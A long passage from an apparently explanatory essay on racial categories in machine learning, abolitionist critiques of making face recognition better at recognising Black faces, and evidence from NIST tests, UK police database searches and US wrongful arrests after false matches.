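|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Ask him to tick a box | Black | Population and illness statistics |
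| Observed race | Ask a stranger who has only seen him | Hispanic | Studying whom the police stop |
| Ancestry | Count his grandparents and go by the majority | White | Studying family origins |

Assigning a label based on ancestry also requires a rule. Under the "one drop rule" that the US census adopted in 1930, census takers would have classified Marcus, with the same four grandparents, as "Negro".

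A program that labels a man's photograph "Hispanic" can be right for a study of police stops but wrong for a table of illness rates. More training cannot make one label right for both in such a case. Hanna and colleagues also point out that a vision system can use only appearance. At best, then, a race classifier estimates what race a stranger would assume at first sight. This estimate can be useful in research on discrimination, but people often present it as the person's race.

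The same confusion affects race data that no computer guessed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The defendants' races came from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had determined them. If deputies judged by sight, the finding would still be serious, but it would be about defendants whom deputies saw as Black rather than defendants who called themselves Black.

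The choice of measure can change a result substantially. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of recording race as predictors of social inequality and found that each produced different results. Hanna and colleagues recommend recording more than one dimension of race where possible and explaining the choice.

### Detecting segregation without racial categories

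Benthall and Haynes are more worried about using the categories at all. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2019) describes a dilemma for anyone designing software that distributes loans, jobs or other resources. Software that ignores race will learn existing inequalities from its data and repeat them, but using racial categories to correct the results helps to entrench categories that exist to rank people.

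Their way out starts from segregation, which they regard as part of what keeps racial categories going. Sociologists commonly measure it with the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the whole city. If 80% of white residents and 20% of Black residents live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. D ranges from 0 in a fully mixed city to 1 in a fully divided one. To calculate it, a researcher must first label everyone as white or Black.

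Benthall and Haynes propose to do without the labels, as follows:

1. Record facts about each person that bear on how others classify them by race, such as physical features, social class and national origin.
2. Add these up for each neighbourhood, adjusting for its size.
3. Use a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the combination of facts that varies most between neighbourhoods.
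4. Score each person on that combination and divide people into groups at some threshold.
5. Check whether the lending or hiring software treats the resulting groups fairly.

They sketch a similar method for friendship networks, with pairs of connected people in place of neighbourhoods. In principle the groups would change as a city changed, and the method might reveal discrimination against people for whom officials have no category.

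The paper's design was "not implemented or tested", and the paper acknowledges that the resulting groups might not match any recognisable race. For example, the biggest difference between neighbourhoods could be income. The paper treats an unexpected division as a discovery, though someone trying to prove racial discrimination might consider it a failure. The method also needs data on physical features, perhaps taken from photographs, so it doesn't stop machines from analysing people's bodies.

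Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this analysis but reject the proposed solution. They argue that people do sort one another by race, and that replacing race with something "race-like" avoids measuring what needs to be measured. Groups derived from housing may be of little use for studying courts or schools. Users would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as many customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results. People would also find it harder to dispute membership of a group that exists only inside a calculation than to dispute a racial label on a form.

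### The colonial history of the categories

The criticisms so far are that the labels are inconsistent or unsuited to their purpose. *Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) adds a historical one. It argues that European colonisers and scientists developed racial categories and a strict division into male and female together, and that gender classifiers continue that project.

Their best evidence that race and gender were connected comes from scientists who treated a large difference between the sexes as a sign of racial superiority. The sexologist Havelock Ellis claimed that white women's broad hips were typical of "the highest human races". He also described Jewish men as wide-hipped and Jewish women as narrow-hipped, and took this as proof of inferiority. These scientists used differences between men and women to help distinguish races, and ranked a people lower if its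 men and women looked more alike.

Colonial governments put similar ideas into practice. In India, British officials regarded the hijra community as sexually deviant, used criminal law against it and hoped for the community's gradual "extinction". In Rwanda, Belgian scientists measured skulls and facial features and ranked Tutsi, Hutu and Twa as separate races. The colonial government introduced segregation in 1931 and identity cards stating each holder's ethnicity in 1933. The perpetrators of the 1994 genocide relied on those cards. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna connect such measurement of skulls and faces with physiognomy, the practice of judging character from facial features. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso used physiognomy to argue that criminality was hereditary.

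Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna also concede that scientists of the period mostly looked for race in the face and skull, and for sex in the rest of the body. They therefore describe a program that classifies gender from a face as a new combination of the two traditions, not a direct copy of a colonial technique.

They draw on early computer science to argue that the combination never worked very well. SexNet, a program from 1991, misclassified 8.1% of faces, against 11.6% for human judges. Another program, from 1992, used 16 facial measurements and classified 87.5% of new faces correctly. This part of the argument is weaker now, because newer programs match the labels on ordinary pictures far more often. But matching the labels "male" and "female" more often gives no reason to think that everyone is one or the other.

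*Binary Optics* (Koch Andersen, 2025) applies the historical argument to algorithms in general, including airport body scanners and digital welfare systems. The paper is a three-page outline of doctoral research intended to trace how colonial classification passed through government statistics into software. The argument needs this research because two practices can resemble each other without one having come from the other, and so far the resemblance is better documented than a historical connection.

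### Whether origins settle the matter

Even if historians documented every step of that route, it would not follow that every present use of the categories is wrong. The US census is a counterexample. Benthall and Haynes describe how its racial categories began in a country that enslaved Black people and limited naturalisation to "free white" persons. After the civil rights movement, the government collected statistics in the same categories, partly to enforce laws against discrimination.

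A critic can judge a present system by this history only if the system keeps whatever made colonial classification wrong. One plausible reason it was wrong is that officials decided what people were by inspecting their bodies, overrode what people said about themselves, and granted or withheld rights accordingly.

Some current uses fit that description closely. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna discuss Giggle, a social network for women that used facial analysis to decide who could join. Its makers acknowledged that trans girls would have trouble with the check and required them to take extra steps. They also described the technology as "Bio-Science, not pseudo-science like phrenology". By contrast, a survey that lets people choose their own answers without penalty keeps the old categories but doesn't involve inspecting anyone. The Berlin ticket machine falls in between, because it classified women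 by their faces but only a small discount was at stake.

On this premise, the history supports banning particular practices but not racial statistics. An abolitionist who wants a broader ban could argue that any official use of the categories sustains the hierarchy. Benthall and Haynes come close to this when they warn that even anti-racist uses entrench the categories. They may be right, but this is a causal claim, and the history of the census gives evidence on both sides. By contrast, Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna leave open whether facial analysis can ever be separated from its colonial background. They suggest that this might be possible in tightly limited projects run for the benefit of marginalised groups and outside military or corporate control.

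### Skin tone and self-identification

Reformers can accept most of this and reply that better measures already exist. One is skin tone, which Buolamwini and Gebru recorded instead of race. It suits tests of cameras and face-analysis software, which respond to light reflected from skin, not to family history. Recording skin tone can also reveal social differences that the single label "Black" would hide. Benthall and Haynes cite research showing that American schools and courts treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones.

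Skin tone is not a substitute for race. People from southern India and West Africa may have the same skin tone but differ in facial features and in how others treat them. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of each group, and the groups are the same size. If its developer cuts the error rate to 2% for the Indians only, the reported error rate for "darker-skinned people" falls to 11%, although nothing has changed for the West Africans. Grouping people by skin tone also misses discrimination over an accent or a surname.

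A developer could add more physical features, as IBM did in Diversity in Faces by measuring facial distances and proportions. Hanna and colleagues warn that this revives some methods of physiognomy, and that others could use such measurements to predict people's character. They also note that Buolamwini and Gebru did not look for a similar substitute for gender.

The other option is to ask people, as Sony did for its benchmark. This is much better for finding out whether a program works for people who describe themselves in a certain way. But a list of boxes limits what people can say, and Americans could not mark more than one race on the census until 2000. Answers may also change with circumstances. A study by Saperstein and Penner found that Americans' racial identification changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare, though critics attribute this to measurement error.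 Self-descriptions can also differ from what a person who discriminates sees. If police stopped Marcus because he looked "Hispanic" to them, a study that recorded only his own answer would count this as the stop of a Black man.

The larger problem arises when developers use these self-reported answers to train a classifier, which then labels people who haven't reported their own identity. If the training data labels Marcus's photograph "Black", the program becomes more likely to give that label to men who look like him, including men who would have ticked "Hispanic".

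## Why does Black studies question inclusion?

Even if a program labeled every Black person as that person wished, it might still leave Black people worse off, depending on who ran it and why. Writers in Black studies, an academic field that grew out of student protests in the United States in the late 1960s, have argued this most forcefully. They write mostly about face recognition, which identifies a particular person, and less about classifiers that assign a race. But reformers propose the same remedy for both, adding the missing faces to the datasets, and these writers object to it.

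### Hassein's argument

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, calls himself a police and prison abolitionist. Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, accepted that the software often fails on Black faces, and said he supported the aims of Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League in the abstract. His argument against adding Black faces runs as follows:

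1. For the foreseeable future, the police and other arms of the state will be the main users of face recognition at any scale that matters.
2. They will use it against Black people, and won't use it to hold the police to account.
3. Software that recognises Black faces more reliably makes that use more effective.
4. So Black people have no reason to support its development.

He supports the first premise with a Georgetown University finding that police face databases cover half of American adults, and with a federal plan to identify every airline passenger leaving the country. For the second, he notes that Baltimore police used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death.

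Hassein's premises support a slightly weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If the police are the main users but not the only ones, Black people may still have some reason to want better software, unless the harm from policing outweighs it. Hassein has in effect judged that it does, since he says that police surveillance is much more prominent in his mind than any other use.

Hassein also claims that inaccurate facial recognition gives Black people a temporary advantage by partly hiding them from the state. This depends on the kind of mistake, a distinction he doesn't make. The software does hide a wanted man if it fails to match him to his own photograph, but it exposes an innocent man to arrest if it matches him to somebody else's.

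In the short term, he suggests demanding that police stop using the technology and developing ways to fool it, such as glasses that obscure the wearer's face from cameras. In the long term, he wants Black communities to design and run their own technologies. He is willing to fix bias in some software whose main customers are not police departments. A month before the essay, he had drafted a proposal to "decolonize" a software library he used to generate rhymes in the style of his favourite rapper.

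### Samudzi on wrongful arrests

Reformers can reply that accuracy protects Black people, because mistaken matches lead to wrongful arrests. Samudzi (2019), in *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, takes this reply seriously and acknowledges the errors. In trials by London's Metropolitan Police, 98.1% of the matches were false. Amazon's Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people.

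She answers that American police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description". She argues that the police have never taken much care over which Black man they arrest, and will not become more careful just because their software improves.

Samudzi supports her argument about software by claiming that prisons exist less to protect the public than to maintain a giant pool of labour. This is the weakest part of her essay, and other abolitionists reject it. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore argued in her 2007 book *Golden Gulag* that few prisoners work for private companies, and that California built so many prisons mainly to absorb surplus land, money, workers and state capacity. Samudzi's argument about software can hold without the labour claim, because it needs only the premise that mistaken identity accounts for a small part of the harm police do to Black people.

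### A camera for apartheid

Both Samudzi and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin discuss a company that made its technology work better on dark skin. For decades, photographic labs calibrated colour film with Kodak's "Shirley cards", which showed a white woman, and people with darker skin came out underexposed. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that raised the flash by 42%, to make up for the extra light that dark skin absorbs. South Africa's apartheid government used the camera to photograph Black people for passbooks, the documents that controlled where they could go.

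An auditor who compared picture quality by skin tone would have rated the ID-2 above ordinary cameras. The people photographed gained nothing, because clearer pictures made the passbook more effective for controlling them. Polaroid's Black employees in the United States saw this at once. Benjamin (2019), in *Coded Exposure*, quotes one of their flyers: "Polaroid Imprisons Black People in 60 Seconds".

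Nobody has settled why Polaroid added the button. The artist Adam Broomberg believes that the company designed the camera for the passbooks. Samudzi also mentions a commercial explanation, that Polaroid wanted to win over furniture and confectionery firms, which had complained that Kodak's film made dark wood and chocolate look bad. Hassein's argument holds under either explanation, since the camera would have taken equally good passbook photographs whatever it was designed for.

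But better film also helped Black people. Benjamin writes that when American schools desegregated, Black parents complained that class photographs blurred their children's features, and they demanded better pictures. They were right to want much the same technical fix as the apartheid government. The case therefore supports judging an improvement by who will use it, as Hassein does with face recognition, but it does not justify opposing inclusion in general.

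### Lanterns and branding irons

Simone Browne provides much of the historical theory behind these essays. She argues in *Dark Matters* (2015) that the methods slaveholders and colonial governments used to watch Black people have shaped surveillance ever since.

One of Browne's examples is a set of eighteenth-century New York City laws that required enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people to carry a lit candle in a lantern if they walked in the streets after dark without a white person. Any white person could stop someone who had no light. In *The Surveillance of Blackness*, an interview with Garcia-Rojas, Browne describes these laws as a legal framework for stop-and-frisk, the modern police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. She also mentions another researcher's comparison with the floodlights that New York's police now leave on all night at some housing projects.

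The lantern illustrates the objection to inclusion, because a brighter and more reliable one would have benefited everyone except the person who had to carry it.

Browne also treats branding as an early form of biometric identification, which means identifying people by measuring or reading their bodies. Slave traders burned marks into people's skin so that others could identify them as property. The comparison is loose, because a branding iron makes a mark while a fingerprint scanner reads one that is already there. But in both cases an institution decides who somebody is by examining their body, whatever the person says.

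Browne (2010) calls the modern version "digital epidermalization", adapting a term from Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist. Fanon described a white child in France pointing at him and shouting "Look, a Negro!" He used "epidermalization" for the way such looks impose a race on a body, so that onlookers see only the skin. *Digital Epidermalization* applies the idea to identity documents and biometric machines. A machine measures a body and compares the result with a stored record or category, and officials treat the output as the truth about the person. Inquest's *From the Branding Iron to Digital Faceprints* gives a recent example from Aurora, Illinois, where a teenager told border agents that he was a US citizen and one of them asked a colleague to scan his face.

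In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, Browne describes another problem, one that accuracy can't solve. She borrows an example from the media scholar John Fiske. Watchers see nothing unusual when white men stand talking in the street and pass something from hand to hand, but they see a reason to intervene when Black men do the same. A camera could record both groups perfectly without changing this, because the difference lies in what the watchers think they are looking at.

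Browne's history is more persuasive about how surveillance has worked than about how face recognition must work. The lantern laws applied to specified groups, whereas a camera films everyone who walks past. The sociologist David Lyon, whom she quotes, says that most surveillance is meant to promote efficiency, welfare or safety, and that social control is seldom the aim. Browne replies that scholars of surveillance have paid too little attention to Black people, for whom traffic stops and street searches are routine. Both could be right, since a system installed to save money can still burden mainly one group.

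### Benjamin on exposure and refusal

In *Race After Technology*, Benjamin (2019) coined the phrase "the New Jim Code", a reference to Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South. It describes new technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but look more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. For example, if police stop Black people more often and use face recognition to do it, a vendor's certificate of equal error rates could make the practice look fair without changing whom officers stop.

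Benjamin calls inclusion and accuracy worthy goals in the abstract, but she asks what they mean for people who become easier to identify "in an unjust set of social relations". She describes a deal in which Zimbabwe's government contracted a China-based company to run face recognition on millions of citizens. The company would get faces that helped its software distinguish between ethnicities, and the government would get tools for its police and other agencies. The deal would greatly improve the representation of African faces in training data, but the citizens would have no rights over the data or the systems built with it. Benjamin also predicts that the deal will help Chinese officials criminalise Black people in China and elsewhere, though she offers no case of this.

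*Informed Refusal* (Benjamin 2016) argues that consent means little unless people can refuse without a penalty. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began testing the DNA of some asylum seekers, and their hair and nails for chemical traces of diet and place, to distinguish Somalis, who could qualify for asylum, from Kenyans, who could not. The agency called the tests voluntary, but its instructions let caseworkers count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. Geneticists protested that the tests could not establish anyone's nationality.

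The same article describes a second case, about who has the right to consent. In 2010, researchers published the genomes of several people from southern Africa, including members of the San. Every participant had consented, in writing or on video, and ethics boards had approved the study. San leaders objected because nobody had approached their councils and the results described the whole community.

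Face data raises the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 Black volunteers sign clear consent forms and are paid well for their photographs by a company that sells to the police. The company's software then gets better at identifying millions of Black people who never consented. Sony's benchmark protects the people in its pictures unusually well, and its terms also limit what users may do with the pictures. Without such limits on use, individual consent does not answer Hassein's objection.

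### Wanting a machine to see you

Ramon Amaro, a theorist of technology, questions the wish to be recognized by algorithms. His book *The Black Technical Object* argues that machine learning inherits from nineteenth-century statistics the practice of defining a norm and measuring people by their distance from it. Scientists of that period used the same methods to rank races. Joy Buolamwini had to put on a white mask before software would detect her, and Amaro reads this as a sign that the system took whiteness as its model of a face. Adding darker faces extends the model to more people, but they are still measured against a standard built into the system.

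Amaro draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that people and technical objects never stop taking shape in relation to their surroundings. Black people could therefore relate to machines without first asking for recognition.

This argument applies more widely than Hassein's, because it covers even a camera that no police force will ever use. It is also harder to assess. A developer could reply that a detector trained on an even mix of faces no longer has a white norm, only a general one. Amaro objects to treating people as deviations from any norm, but a program can't find faces without some model of what a face looks like. Someone who only wants a webcam to work might not feel they had given anything up.

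### Where this idea of abolition comes from

Hassein ends with a call to destroy oppressive systems and build new ones. In combining the two, he follows a tradition that goes back to W. E. B. Du Bois. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), Du Bois used the term "abolition democracy" for the movement whose supporters believed that freed people needed schools, land and the vote as well as a legal end to slavery. He argued that the country abandoned this programme in the 1870s, and that Southern states then forced many Black people back into conditions close to slavery.

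Angela Davis applied the idea to prisons in *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003) and *Abolition Democracy* (2005). She argued that American prisons had taken over some of slavery's functions, and that ending them would require good schools, health care and other institutions that make prisons unnecessary. Gilmore likewise describes abolition as mostly building things. Both helped found Critical Resistance, an American group that campaigns against prisons and policing.

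In this tradition, abolishing police face recognition would be a step towards a larger goal. Since abolitionists don't expect police forces to disappear soon, they need a way to decide which smaller changes to support in the meantime.

### Testing a reform

Many of them use a distinction that André Gorz, an Austrian-born French philosopher, drew in *Strategy for Labor*, his 1964 book on trade union strategy. A "reformist" reform is limited to what the existing system can easily accommodate. A "non-reformist" reform is based on what people need and shifts power towards them, so that further changes become easier to win. Prison abolitionists have turned this into a test of whether a change leaves the system with less money, fewer tools and a smaller reach, or strengthens it.

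To apply the test to "adding Black faces to a police data set", one has to know which data set is meant, because face recognition uses two. Developers train the program on one collection of pictures, and police search another, the gallery, for a match. Georgetown researchers, whom Benjamin quotes in *Coded Exposure*, found that African Americans were over-represented in police galleries and that the software was especially bad at recognising them.

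| Change | Likely effect | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Add Black faces to the training pictures | Searches work better on people whom police already search for most | Strengthens the system |
| Add Black faces to the gallery | Police can find more Black people | Strengthens the system |
| Delete gallery pictures of people without convictions | Police can find fewer people | Shrinks the system |
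| Require a judge's approval for each search | Fewer searches, but a firmer legal basis for the rest | Unclear |
| Publish error rates by race | The city may cancel the contract or buy a better program | Unclear |
| Forbid police to use face recognition | Police lose the tool | Shrinks the system |

Adding training pictures clearly fails the test, because it gives the police a more capable tool and the vendor an answer to its critics. The test is of limited use in less clear cases such as audits, since the same audit can lead to a cancelled contract in one city and an upgrade in another. Abolitionists who agree about the goal can therefore disagree about an audit.

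The test also assumes that less policing is better. It neither can nor is meant to persuade someone who thinks that police make Black neighbourhoods safer.

### Faces for gift cards

In October 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contract workers for Google had paid dark-skinned people with $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned. Some of the workers said managers had told them to look for homeless people in Atlanta, to hurry people past the consent form and to present the scan as a game. Google said it wanted the face-unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone to work securely across skin tones, and it suspended the project.

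An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, describes scans of Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and connects them with "predatory inclusion". It takes the term from the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, whose 2019 book *Race for Profit* is about housing. Until the late 1960s, American lenders and federal agencies shut most Black people out of the mortgage market. The government then began to insure loans to poor buyers, and speculators sold many Black families run-down houses at inflated prices. When buyers defaulted, the government covered the debt, so the lenders lost little, but the families lost their homes.

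The comparison fits in one important way. Google needed dark-skinned faces because earlier data sets had left them out, and the workers looked for those faces among people who could least afford to turn down $5. But the harm was much smaller than losing a house. A phone that unlocks reliably is also a real benefit, though homeless people in Atlanta were unlikely to buy a Pixel 4.

The case also involves two different objections that are easy to confuse. In Taylor's history, the bad terms did the damage, and better terms would have prevented much of it. Google could have met that objection by paying people properly and explaining the scan, much as Sony later did. Hassein's objection would still apply if the police ended up with the software, even if Google had paid each person $1,000.

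### Phones and medicine

Phone unlocking is a problem for Hassein's argument too, because his first premise does not hold when the phone's owner is the user. If the software confuses dark-skinned faces with one another, a stranger may be able to open a Black customer's phone, so that customer has good reason to want the software fixed.

The case for inclusion is clearer still in medicine. A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs and misses it on dark skin could lead to deaths. Benjamin's own research contains a similar example from 2013, when she attended a workshop where San council members met genome researchers after the dispute over consent. One council member complained that the clinic's medicine often made people feel worse. The participants tentatively agreed that this was partly because doctors lacked genetic information about the San. The council members had just objected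 to one study, but they could see the value of another, provided they had a say in it.

A defender of Hassein can answer that data and software made for one purpose can be reused for another. A program that unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face can, with some changes, compare a face with a police gallery. People also break promises about how they will use what they collect. Benjamin recounts that members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, gave blood for research on diabetes, and that scientists then used it for studies the donors had not agreed to.

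This reply is fairly strong for phones, because police vendors need the same kind of face images that phone companies collect, and customers have to trust the company or the law to keep those images from the vendors. It is weak for medicine, because close-up photographs of moles would not help anyone find a suspect.

### The cost of going unrecognised

People whom machines can't recognise may also lose things they need. The African American Intellectual History Society's review of Benjamin's *Race After Technology* describes an automated passport system that could not recognise the features of people of colour. In India, hundreds of welfare programmes require Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to biometric data. Benjamin cites reports that children went without school lunches because the system could not authenticate them.

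She writes that such schemes create "digital untouchables". A critic of inclusion could add that a government should not make lunch depend on authentication. That seems right, and it shows that the harm of going unrecognised often comes from a decision to make recognition compulsory. But governments rarely reverse such decisions quickly, and a child who needs lunch this week is better off if the scanner works.

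When British forces left New York in 1783, officials kept a ledger, called the Book of Negroes, of about 3,000 formerly enslaved people who were leaving with them. It recorded their scars, disabilities and complexions, and Browne regards it as an ancestor of biometric travel documents. Yet being listed was a way to freedom, so people who had escaped slavery argued for a place in the book before a tribunal at Fraunces Tavern, against slaveholders who claimed them as property.

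Benjamin writes that Black people have suffered from both neglect and overexposure, and that people can refuse only what they have first been offered. She recommends controlling what one reveals and to whom. Someone could follow that advice and still want a passport machine that works and no police cameras.

### Disagreement among Black writers

Scholars in Black studies disagree about inclusion, as do Black technologists and activists. *Automated Anti-Blackness* (Nkonde, 2020) also starts from the history of Black surveillance in New York, but ends by recommending ways to regulate face recognition. *Defund Facial Recognition*, an essay by an activist whose mother lived through FBI surveillance in the 1960s, links the technology to the demand to cut police budgets. Deborah Raji, Buolamwini's co-author on the follow-up audit, recalled on the Radical AI podcast episode *IBM, Microsoft, and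 Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology* that she had long thought a product was fine if it worked. She became alarmed after she joined an engineering team and found that many data sets had no faces like hers.

Some Black people have wanted more surveillance, on their own terms. Browne told Garcia-Rojas about Marie Van Brittan Brown, a nurse in Queens who often worked nights and worried about crime when the police were slow to respond. In 1966 she and her husband designed a home security system with a camera and a remote-controlled door, and later patents for video doorbells cite theirs. The Browns controlled the camera themselves, which fits Hassein's hope for technology that Black communities run. But they also complained that the police did too little, which his essay doesn't account for.

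The sharpest disagreement is between Buolamwini and her abolitionist critics. Buolamwini (2019) told Congress she had founded the Algorithmic Justice League to create "more ethical and inclusive technology". Benjamin quotes her asking what will happen to innocent people if nobody improves the software that identifies them as suspects and police keep using it. Benjamin answers that an algorithm cannot detect innocence or criminality, because institutions create both through the way they deal with people in a society that treats Blackness as criminal.

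That answer offers little help to a man jailed for a robbery someone else committed, whom more accurate software might have cleared. Benjamin's point applies more directly to a protester whom the police correctly identify, and who would have been safer if the software had failed.

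## Would more accurate recognition reduce the harm?

Whether better software would reduce harm overall depends partly on how often face recognition leads police to jail the wrong person and how often it helps them correctly identify a protester. Police and immigration agencies now use it widely enough to provide some evidence, although nobody has a complete count of either kind of case.

### False matches, missed matches and thresholds

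A face recognition program scores how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match pairs photographs of two different people, while a false non-match fails to pair two photographs of the same person. As in gender classification, raising the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, in this case producing fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

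Whether a false match or a false non-match does more damage depends on how the system is used. In a 2019 news release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Patrick Grother, who works on the agency's face recognition tests, explained that a false non-match on a phone may be only an inconvenience, because the owner can try again. A false match in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

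The size of the database matters as well. If a program wrongly matches a fraction f of all pairs of different people, and a search compares one new photograph with N stored ones, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, the chance of a false match in a search of 10,000 stored photographs is about 26%. For a group whose rate is ten times as high, it is about 95%. So a gap between groups that hardly matters when a phone compares two pictures can become serious in a police search. The formula is only a guide, since some search programs work differently and need their own tests, according to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page on differences between groups.

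### What NIST has found since 2019

NIST's 2019 study covered nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers and was the first to measure group differences in database searches, according to its bulletin *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*. With many programs, false matches were ten or even a hundred times as common for some groups as for others, and the higher rates generally affected Asian and Black people. Even CaraComp, which sells face comparison, repeats the tenfold and hundredfold figures in *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026).

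False non-matches depend heavily on picture quality, and can occur when a dark-skinned person's photograph is badly lit. False matches, however, occur even with excellent pictures, because a program may give higher similarity scores to strangers from one group than to strangers from another. NIST says this can happen when the training pictures include too few people from a group. Better cameras would therefore do little to reduce false matches, but better training data might help, as reformers have long argued.

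NIST now updates its figures as developers submit new programs. It sets each program's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the false match rate between people of the same age group, sex and region of birth. Region of birth is an imperfect stand-in for race. The published ratios compare people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe, so they don't directly show how a program performs on Black and white Americans.

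Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that different developers now led the rankings but that the differences between groups persisted. Overall accuracy has improved much more clearly. In slides that follow one Denver company's programs from 2017 to 2026, Grother describes "broad durable gains" in avoiding false non-matches and lists the use of old programs as a risk.

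The Security Industry Association, a vendors' trade body, points out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that NIST tests any program a developer submits, and that the weaker ones are less likely to reach customers. That is probably true in general, but British police have spent years using a program with very large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups.

### The British police database

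In the Police National Database, UK police forces search about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people they detain. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's search program on photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets who had stated their own ethnicity. The program looked for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people.

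The table gives results from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). The second column shows how often the program found people who were in the database, and the columns to its right show how often it returned a match for people who were not. All figures except the thresholds are percentages.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
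|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the high rate for Black people comes almost entirely from women; the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. A false match harms the person wrongly picked from the database, not the unknown person in the search photograph, and most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same group as that unknown person.

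Police had a way to remove most of this bias but stopped using it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the order the following month.

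Many of the lost leads may have been wrong ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct finds by only about 7 percentage points. But real search pictures are often worse than those used in the laboratory, and a blurred picture of the right man may also score below a strict threshold. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold they use, so outsiders can't tell how many correct leads the forces lost.

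The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police* acknowledges that ministers had known since October 2024. By then Cognitec had released several newer versions, and the company told Biometric Update that these had significantly reduced bias.

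Tests of the planned replacement are the best evidence that better software can remove the trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers. Across a wide range of thresholds, the new program found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the database and returned nobody in searches for people who were not. Even at a looser setting, with false matches in 5% of searches, the only significant difference in false matches was by age. However, the test pictures were generally good, with each face large and in focus.

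Ordinary police work does not always meet those conditions. Government inspectors reported in November 2026 that officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that the inspectors still found the program more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead and not evidence, and others acted on matches without checking them enough.

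### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (April 2026) names 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that has sued police over several of the cases. By June the ACLU's count was at least 15, according to Askhoma's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools*, a repost of a WIRED article. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a figure of at least nine as of March. The ACLU's count is easier to check because it includes each person's name.

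Yu and Wessler write that most of the people arrested were Black, without giving a number. This fits the evidence that programs make more false matches on Black faces, but it would also be expected if police search for Black suspects more often or hold more pictures of Black people. The list can't separate these explanations, and it is surely incomplete, since people can complain about a search only after finding out that it happened.

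One of the 14, Kimberlee Williams, is a white grandmother from Oklahoma who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives in three counties compared the photographs by eye and thought Williams and the suspect looked alike. They did not check where she had been, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. The ACLU says they also hid their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant.

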